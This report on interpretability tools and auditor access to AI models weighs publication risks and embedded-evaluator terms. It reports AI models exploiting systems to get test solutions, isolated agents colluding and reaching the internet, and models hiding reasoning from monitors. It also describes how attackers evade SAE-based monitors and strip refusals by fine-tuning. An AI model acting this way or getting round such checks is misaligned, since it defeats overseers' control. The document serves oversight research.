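Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give some idea of how much it helps to know the possible answers. They tested four activation oracles on models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The oracles identified the word 22 to 43% of the time when they answered in their own words, and 53 to 65% of the time when they scored each of 20 candidate words. Guessing from the 20 candidates would be right 5% of the time. Part of the gain came from ruling out useless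 answers such as "secret". Torrielli and colleagues point out that an auditor looking for a hidden objective has no list of candidates.

This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a developer testing a particular safeguard can use the same score as the attacker and run the same search before release. The score can also mislead the attacker. A judge model may count a reply as harmful even when its instructions are wrong, and a novice who asked for them can't easily tell.

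An attacker also needs only one flaw, while an auditor has to judge the whole model. If a model has 100 possible weaknesses, and testing leaves a 2% chance that each is still open, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Several layers of defence are harder to beat than one. An attacker who can beat each of three independent safeguards 30% of the time gets past all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Barez and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of safeguards, since similar ones are likely to share a weakness, which would raise that figure. An auditor has to search everything only to claim that the model is safe, since finding one serious flaw is enough to stop a release.

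Defenders' clearest advantage is access to the weights, which the developer of a closed model has and most attackers don't. *Claudini*'s algorithms need the target's gradients, and the attack strings that Winninger and colleagues found on one model rarely worked on another. An attacker who steals the weights would avoid both limits. An independent auditor without the weights faces the same limits as most attackers.

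Developers also have a growing need for tools that examine a model's internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who relies on the written reasoning, a black-box method, may therefore miss more. A white-box tool that works equally well on older and newer models would then help the auditor more on the newer model.

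Fine-tuning already gives an attacker who has a model's weights most of what interpretability could offer for removing refusals. Developers have trained models to resist tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo this training within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Publishing interpretability methods and tools could help attackers more with other tasks, such as finding which private facts a model has stored or which internal signals a monitor tracks, because fine-tuning is not designed for them.

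### What researchers have released

The *Claudini* researchers released all the attacks their agents discovered and the code for evaluating them. They saw little potential for high-risk misuse, because the attacks are not a large jump in strength and need gradient access to the target model. They also argued that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not the attacks are published, and that secrecy therefore helps only "the attackers who would find them anyway".

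The need for gradients is a good reason. The last argument is weaker because it covers only attackers skilled enough to find the flaws themselves, and publication also reaches less skilled people. The study's results suggest that a collection of working code matters, because Claude did much worse without the library of earlier methods, even though it could have looked them up online. The researchers had not told it to search, so this doesn't isolate the value of the code. Still, an attacker's agent could now start from the enlarged library, and so could a developer's agent testing a defence before release.

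Coding agents also weaken the common compromise of publishing a paper but withholding its code. In 2020 an attacker needed considerable skill to rebuild a method from its description, but agents can now do much of that work. They may also reduce the skill auditors need. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, noted that using interpretability to search a system for weak points still took "very expert humans", and asked how specialists in other fields could do it for their own applications.

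Anthropic released the training code for NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so that other researchers could build on them. It made similar choices for other tools. Its circuit-tracing library works on popular open-weight models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code and a public demonstration on an open model for a method that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Anthropic has not released an NLA for Claude. One possible reason, apart from security policy, is that an NLA is built from copies of the model it reads, so publishing Claude's would amount to publishing a modified Claude.

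Auditors adopted the method quickly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published six months after the original paper, describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as common in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. The paper also describes changes to the training recipe meant to reduce unsupported claims and the compute needed to cover long transcripts.

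Torrielli and colleagues released their code, their oracles and 40 new secret-word models. Their own secrets were synthetic, but they warned that people could use such tools on models fine-tuned on private data. Their results show why this is a risk, because someone who wants to know which of 20 patients appears in a clinic's training data already has the list of candidates that an auditor lacks. A later patch would not protect copies of the model that people had already downloaded, so the clinic's best protection would be to keep the records out of the training data or keep the weights private.

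NLAs raise a related worry, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. A reader could infer these traits from the conversation, so the NLA may add little for someone who already has the text.

People can also tamper with published tools. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied this weakness in SAEs using only public models and a harmless payload, a line of code that prints "Hello World". An auditor who downloads an SAE from a stranger therefore has to consider whether someone has tampered with it.

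### How much to withhold

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and to withhold some of them. But they oppose restricting interpretability research itself, because open work lets others replicate results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They think developers could prepare for openness by testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how those safeguards work.

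*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, proposes tighter limits on publication. It rejects complete openness as the default and distinguishes a release that "merely documents a weakness" from one that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Public reports might contain overall results, broad types of attack, scoring methods and sanitised examples. Releasing more would depend on how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how widely an attacker could exploit it and whether anyone can patch it.

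By that standard, *Claudini*'s code is a candidate for restriction, since it saves an attacker work. One argument against restricting it is that the code saves little work for an attacker who could fine-tune the model instead. Another is that outsiders can't properly check results published only as totals. For instance, if a word list had misclassified refusals as compliance, readers would need to see the model's replies to notice. As a partial solution, Shevlane and Dafoe mention circulating some material only among researchers.

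*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a paper in a neighbouring field, is about people who manipulate which web pages AI search engines cite. It reports measurements because companies already sell this service and defenders need the numbers to set priorities, but it withholds the templates for generating content. The equivalent for attacks on a model's internals would be to publish the success rate and the access required, but withhold working attack strings for systems in use.

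The argument for secrecy is stronger for monitors. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. The articles that got past a detector were harder to detect, which is one reason not to make a detector freely available. Similarly, Barez and colleagues say that if a monitor watches SAE features, an attacker who knows the features can look for inputs that don't activate them. They add that capable models might also learn to hide information from published methods. A developer could publish how its monitor works and how often it errs without naming the features. It should still test the monitor against someone who knows them, because the list of features may leak.

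Some researchers worry more about misplaced trust than about attackers. Franco and colleagues see a possible, indirect risk that people will use circuit findings to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they consider over-reliance on automated explanations a more practical concern. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a method for putting SAE features into words, includes both warnings. Publishing a tool without its error rates risks misplaced trust, since a false "no problem found" can lead a developer to release a flawed model.

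### Knowledge that a model never learned

For open-weight models, the most durable protection may be to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because a search of the weights can recover only what training put there. If a four-digit code appears nowhere in the training data and nothing in the data depends on it, training would produce the same weights whatever the code was. No tool that reads the weights could then have a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. Removing refusals doesn't help either, because the model doesn't contain the code. Fine-tuning can add it, but only if the attacker already has it.

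Real knowledge is rarely isolated, so a model that has learned general biology might work out some of what a filter removed from its training data. Whether filtering protects a model therefore needs to be tested.

O'Brien and colleagues tested it with the filtered models that Barez and colleagues cite. They trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The main filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. The strict version removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly,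 with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. This is impressive because the attacker in this test was supplying relevant text as well as trying to draw out what the model already knew. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data, so a richer attacker could fine-tune on more text.

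Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing information, because the filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might also put them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful topics. This helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

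The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount of training so that the unfiltered model would score 50% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from what was left in its training data. The Kimi K3.1 Pro result suggests the same for hacking.

Only the original developer can defend a model by filtering its training data, and it has to decide to do so before training. Releasing a filtered version later doesn't change the copies of the original that people have kept.

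## Who should have access to a model's internals, and on what terms

An outside auditor of a closed model can usually send it text and read its replies, but can't use SAEs, steering or most fine-tuning tests unless the developer agrees to deeper access. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. The published terms give evaluators fairly generous access to documents and staff, but seldom mention activations or weights. Several of the most useful audit methods need neither, which makes the omission less serious.

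### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) begins with the limits of testing a model through queries alone. A finite number of queries can prove that a flaw exists but, without further assumptions, can't prove that there are none. Testers also have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. If the model is deployed with a filter, a black-box tester can't study the two separately.

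White-box access lets auditors use gradient attacks, interpretability tools and fine-tuning, and also attack a model's activations directly. Attacks on activations can push a model into states that might be very hard to reach with a prompt, so a model that withstands them offers stronger assurance. To show the value of interpretability, Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users according to their politics. Reading replies can only give the auditor examples for or against this. But if no classifier could tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's activations, the model could hardly be adapting to the difference. The reasoning is sound, but it is hard to establish that no classifier could do this, because the ones tested may fail only because they are too weak or read the wrong layer.

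The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Later experiments support this kind of access best, since the human teams in Anthropic's auditing game won by finding the right training documents. They also support access for fine-tuning, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. The case for gradient attacks on language models looks weaker than it did in 2024, because Nasr and colleagues did equally well without gradients against one defence.

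*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access. Black-box tests work on any type of model, record what the system does, and carry fewer of the risks that come with deeper access. The paper calls this access the necessary minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues propose. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors publish what access they had. This would help whether or not auditors need more than black-box access, because nobody can interpret a clean result without that information.

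### What a developer could lose

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Auditors may also learn trade secrets, such as how the developer trained the model. And some audits require a version of the model that would be dangerous if misused. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute models without guardrails, along with prototypes of its safeguards, so that the institute could test protections against biological misuse.

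Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that stored the weights of several competing models would be a far more attractive target.

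Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to a level developers already accept from their own employees. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because competitors try to hire them. This argument is persuasive for know-how but less so for weights, because a single theft is enough to leak them and every extra copy adds another chance of theft. If each organisation that holds a copy has a 1% chance per year of losing it, five independent holders have a 4.9% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.99⁵). It therefore makes sense to keep the weights with the developer and run the auditor's work there.

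### From open weights to embedded staff

| Arrangement | What an auditor can do | What could leak | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything that needs only the model, including fine-tuning and training new reading tools | Nothing further about the weights, which are public | The auditor |
| Remote queries on the developer's machines | Whatever the interface permits, from chat to activations and fine-tuning | Query results, and possibly enough numbers to reconstruct weights | Set by contract |
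| Secure enclave | Run approved code on a model that the auditor cannot copy | Whatever the approved code outputs, or more if the hardware has a flaw | Set by contract, with outputs agreed beforehand |
| Secure room on the developer's site | Work directly with the weights | What people remember or smuggle out | Set by contract, usually with a confidentiality agreement |
| Embedded staff | Use internal tools, read documents and question employees, within the agreed scope | The widest range of company secrets | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions |

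Open weights give an auditor the most freedom to work on the model, but they don't necessarily come with the training data. The auditor may therefore be able to inspect every activation and still lack the kind of training documents that decided the auditing game.

Remote access can be almost as powerful as full white-box access. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets auditors run any process on a model without copying its parameters. They classify it as supporting every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that full white-box access does. OpenAI offered a limited version commercially when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights.

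Such an interface can be unsafe even if no weights may leave the developer's machines, because an auditor may be able to work out the weights from intermediate values. In the toy network with middle values h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, an auditor who can read the middle layer sends the input (1, 0) and gets (1, 1), then sends (0, 1) and gets (1, −1). These four numbers are the four weights of the first layer. Real models are much harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues warn that some intermediate values could make it possible. Sharing a small subset of the weights, by contrast, might be harmless. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

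Limiting how much data leaves the developer's machines would be a more direct protection. Suppose each activation is a list of 8,000 numbers, at two bytes per number. Exporting the activations at one layer for 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each would produce 8 gigabytes of data. If the auditor's probe ran on the developer's machines and returned only one number per token, the export would shrink to 1 megabyte. The auditor could still explore the activations freely on those machines.

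Casper and colleagues describe another proposal, in which auditors get a mock model and mock data. Auditors develop their tests on these, then submit the finished code to run on the real model. This suits a fixed test better than an open investigation, in which each result determines the next experiment. An auditing agent might need dozens of rounds, and if a person had to approve each one, it would lose most of its speed advantage.

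A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer's hardware where a program can run without anyone, including the machine's owner, being able to read its memory. The developer and the auditor can both check which program is running before they load the model and the tests. The enclave could also hide the auditor's tests from the developer, so the developer couldn't train the model to pass them. However, running the reading tools in an enclave is expensive because an NLA requires two more large models inside it.

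Evaluators have tried cross-company access to unreleased models, but they worked mainly with text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering). METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. It reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pilot is good evidence that competitors will give the same outsider access to unreleased models. It did not test remote white-box tools, because a chain of thought is text that the model wrote and may omit information that the activations contain.

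Working on site lets auditors use such tools more flexibly, but they have to be there in person. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also cite financial auditing, where contracts and US law impose confidentiality and restrict conflicts of interest. These precedents show that companies can tolerate inspectors who see their secrets. But auditors of a model's internals still lack the established methods that nuclear inspectors and accountants have for deciding what counts as a violation.

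### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. A model can cause harm while its developer uses it internally, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

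Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it is granting this access because it can't publish all the evidence relevant to safety, since some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can examine that evidence privately and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

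*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. METR's tools are roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

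The reported terms don't mention weights or activations. Parity would let METR run an NLA or an SAE itself if Anthropic's risk assessors can. If they rely on the interpretability team for those results, METR may have to as well. The exception for architectures could also matter more for white-box findings than for behavioural ones, because a reader may need to know which layer a tool read and what the model does there.

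METR's first major results from inside Anthropic did not depend on white-box tools. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This access let METR disagree with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

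Readers can check little of this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For the review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than its October terms describe. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't repeat its reasoning.

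In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on such judgements. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgements. Her objection is especially strong for white-box findings. Two competent auditors could read the same NLA explanation differently, and over a third of its claims about general themes may be unsupported by the text. If the developer redacts the explanation, nobody else can tell which auditor was right.

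### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work, and Transluce details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Access described | Are weights or activations named? |
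|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some staff | No |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | "Model internals", without saying which |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | No |
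| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | No |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some stage of training, so access to one could range from sending it prompts to downloading it. OpenAI specifies that METR's access is for sampling, which means having the checkpoint produce text. Comparing text from successive checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared during training, which testing only the finished model cannot. But sampling alone does not let METR run a probe.

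Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, is the only one of the four organisations whose description mentions internals. Its task is to analyse what happens inside the model, so its work will almost certainly involve activations. It will publish some findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The organisations whose main job is to inform the public have no stated access to internals.

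Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

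Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on every request for further access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn what it finds in the models that outsiders are least able to test. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If the committee acts on them, this gives some protection against a result being suppressed.

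Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on Apollo's pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

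The restriction on conversations is probably a greater loss than it appears. An auditor with a fixed list of contacts can ask about known problems, but an employee who volunteers an unfamiliar one may point to a training run or data set that the auditor would never have requested. Still, the agreements give outsiders more access than they usually had under earlier arrangements. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early checkpoints and let them test particular capabilities with their own methods.

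### What the law requires

Developers set the details of all these arrangements voluntarily and can narrow or end them. The law so far gives regulators more rights to access models than it gives independent auditors. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other appropriate technical means and tools, including source code. That wording is broad enough to cover activations, but the article mentions neither activations nor weights. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

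The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but lets developers do this themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance, goes further. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, which can include activations, gradients and token scores. It also calls for independent external evaluators to take part unless certain exceptions apply. But it requires access to internals only where appropriate, and developers may weigh the security risks. For independent research after release, the code lists access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards, but not to activations.

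Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in a US state law. A duty to undergo an audit does not by itself give the auditor access to a model's internals. A real audit could rely entirely on documents and interviews to check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures, but it would not reveal a hidden objective.

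### Whether the terms fit the evidence

The experiments suggest a different order of priorities from the usual ranking of access, in which the weights come last and count for most.

| Method | Result in the experiments | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion with many varied prompts | The most successful tool in AuditBench | An interface that accepts any transcript |
| Search of the training data | Decisive for the human teams in the auditing game | A search service that covers all the data |
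| Fine-tuning on a correct answer | Exposed one of two sandbagging models | A training service on the developer's machines |
| Comparison with the original model | Identified the subject of narrow fine-tuning in 91% of cases | Activations from both versions |
| NLA without training data | Found a hidden objective in 12 to 15% of runs, against under 3% without it | Activations, and two models built from the target |

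An auditor could use all five without taking a copy of the weights, and the first two require no access to internals. A developer could offer raw text completion almost immediately, yet none of OpenAI's published descriptions mentions it. Transluce may run some of its own tools on the models, but these can use the technique only if the interface accepts text without the chat template. Developers may hesitate because writing the start of a model's reply is also an easy way to get past its refusals. That is a good reason not to offer raw completion to everyone, but vetted evaluators on monitored accounts should still have it, especially since OpenAI has already given government testers models without guardrails.

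Training-data search looks better covered, since Apollo will receive "relevant training data", but the developer may not know what is relevant. In the auditing game, nothing about the odd recipes suggested searching for documents about reward models. A service that let the auditor search the whole collection would avoid this problem. It could return short passages and record every query, so the auditor would never hold the full data set. Private or licensed text would need further protection, perhaps by letting the auditor read some passages only on site.

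Activations matter more when the relevant reasoning never appears in the text. One of Apollo's four questions is whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert oversight. Chains of thought show only the reasoning that a model writes down. To examine unwritten reasoning, Apollo would need at least a probe or an NLA that it could run through OpenAI's systems. It would not need either tool to audit whether staff followed a safety procedure.

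More access would not help an auditor who can't use it. AuditBench's agents ignored some of their tools and misread the output of others. In EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says that for human evaluators, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Access agreements could include practice on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws. If an assessor first had to find those flaws through the same interface, readers would have a measured detection rate to help them interpret a clean result.

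### The auditing agent as an insider

An auditing agent on a developer's systems can have the same access as a human auditor, but it works faster and may run in hundreds of copies. It also reads text written by the model it is investigating, and that text could mislead it or contain instructions that it follows by mistake. Developers should therefore treat it as an insider whose judgement they can't fully trust. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents, nation-states and human insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems. They recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes.

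In 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability internally in what it called a highly isolated environment, with network access limited to installing software packages. OpenAI reports that the models nevertheless exploited weaknesses in its own systems and Hugging Face's to obtain the test's solutions. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that many had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

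Outside evaluators can also lose control of a model on their own systems, without anyone stealing it. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during third-party hacking evaluations, including one by the UK AI Security Institute. These models had reduced safeguards and were being tested for hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary auditing agent would misbehave.

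Narrow permissions limit the damage that an agent or a stolen key can do. An agent that investigates a model with an NLA has to send prompts, choose positions in the text and read the explanations. It doesn't need to edit weights, export activations or open a network connection. An agent that steers a model needs to change activations, but it can do this on a temporary copy that no customer uses. Permission to fine-tune should also apply only to a copy, which the developer deletes afterwards. The keys that grant these permissions should expire when the task ends, so that a stolen key is much less useful.

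The agents should be isolated from one another as well as from the internet. The audit's evidence would be weaker if one agent built on another's work, as one tried to do in the *Claudini* experiments. Twenty runs that reach the same conclusion can support one another if they were separate, but they may count as only one run if the agents read each other's notes.

Logs let others check what an agent did, provided the agent can't alter them. They should record every prompt, tool call, intervention and result, because a correct report does not prove that the agent examined the model. The logs also need protection, because they may contain private training text or a working method of bypassing a safeguard.

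People can't read everything that many agents produce, and random checks are a weak way to catch rare misconduct. Suppose an audit has 2,000 sessions, ten of which include a serious breach of the rules, and a reviewer reads a random 5%. The chance of seeing at least one breach is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Software can rank the sessions so that reviewers start with the most suspicious ones, which worked well in the sabotage study by Treutlein and colleagues. Ranking will still miss some breaches, so a person should also approve any request for wider permissions and any export of data before it happens. Ordinary queries need not be approved individually, because the wait would make the agent too slow to be useful.
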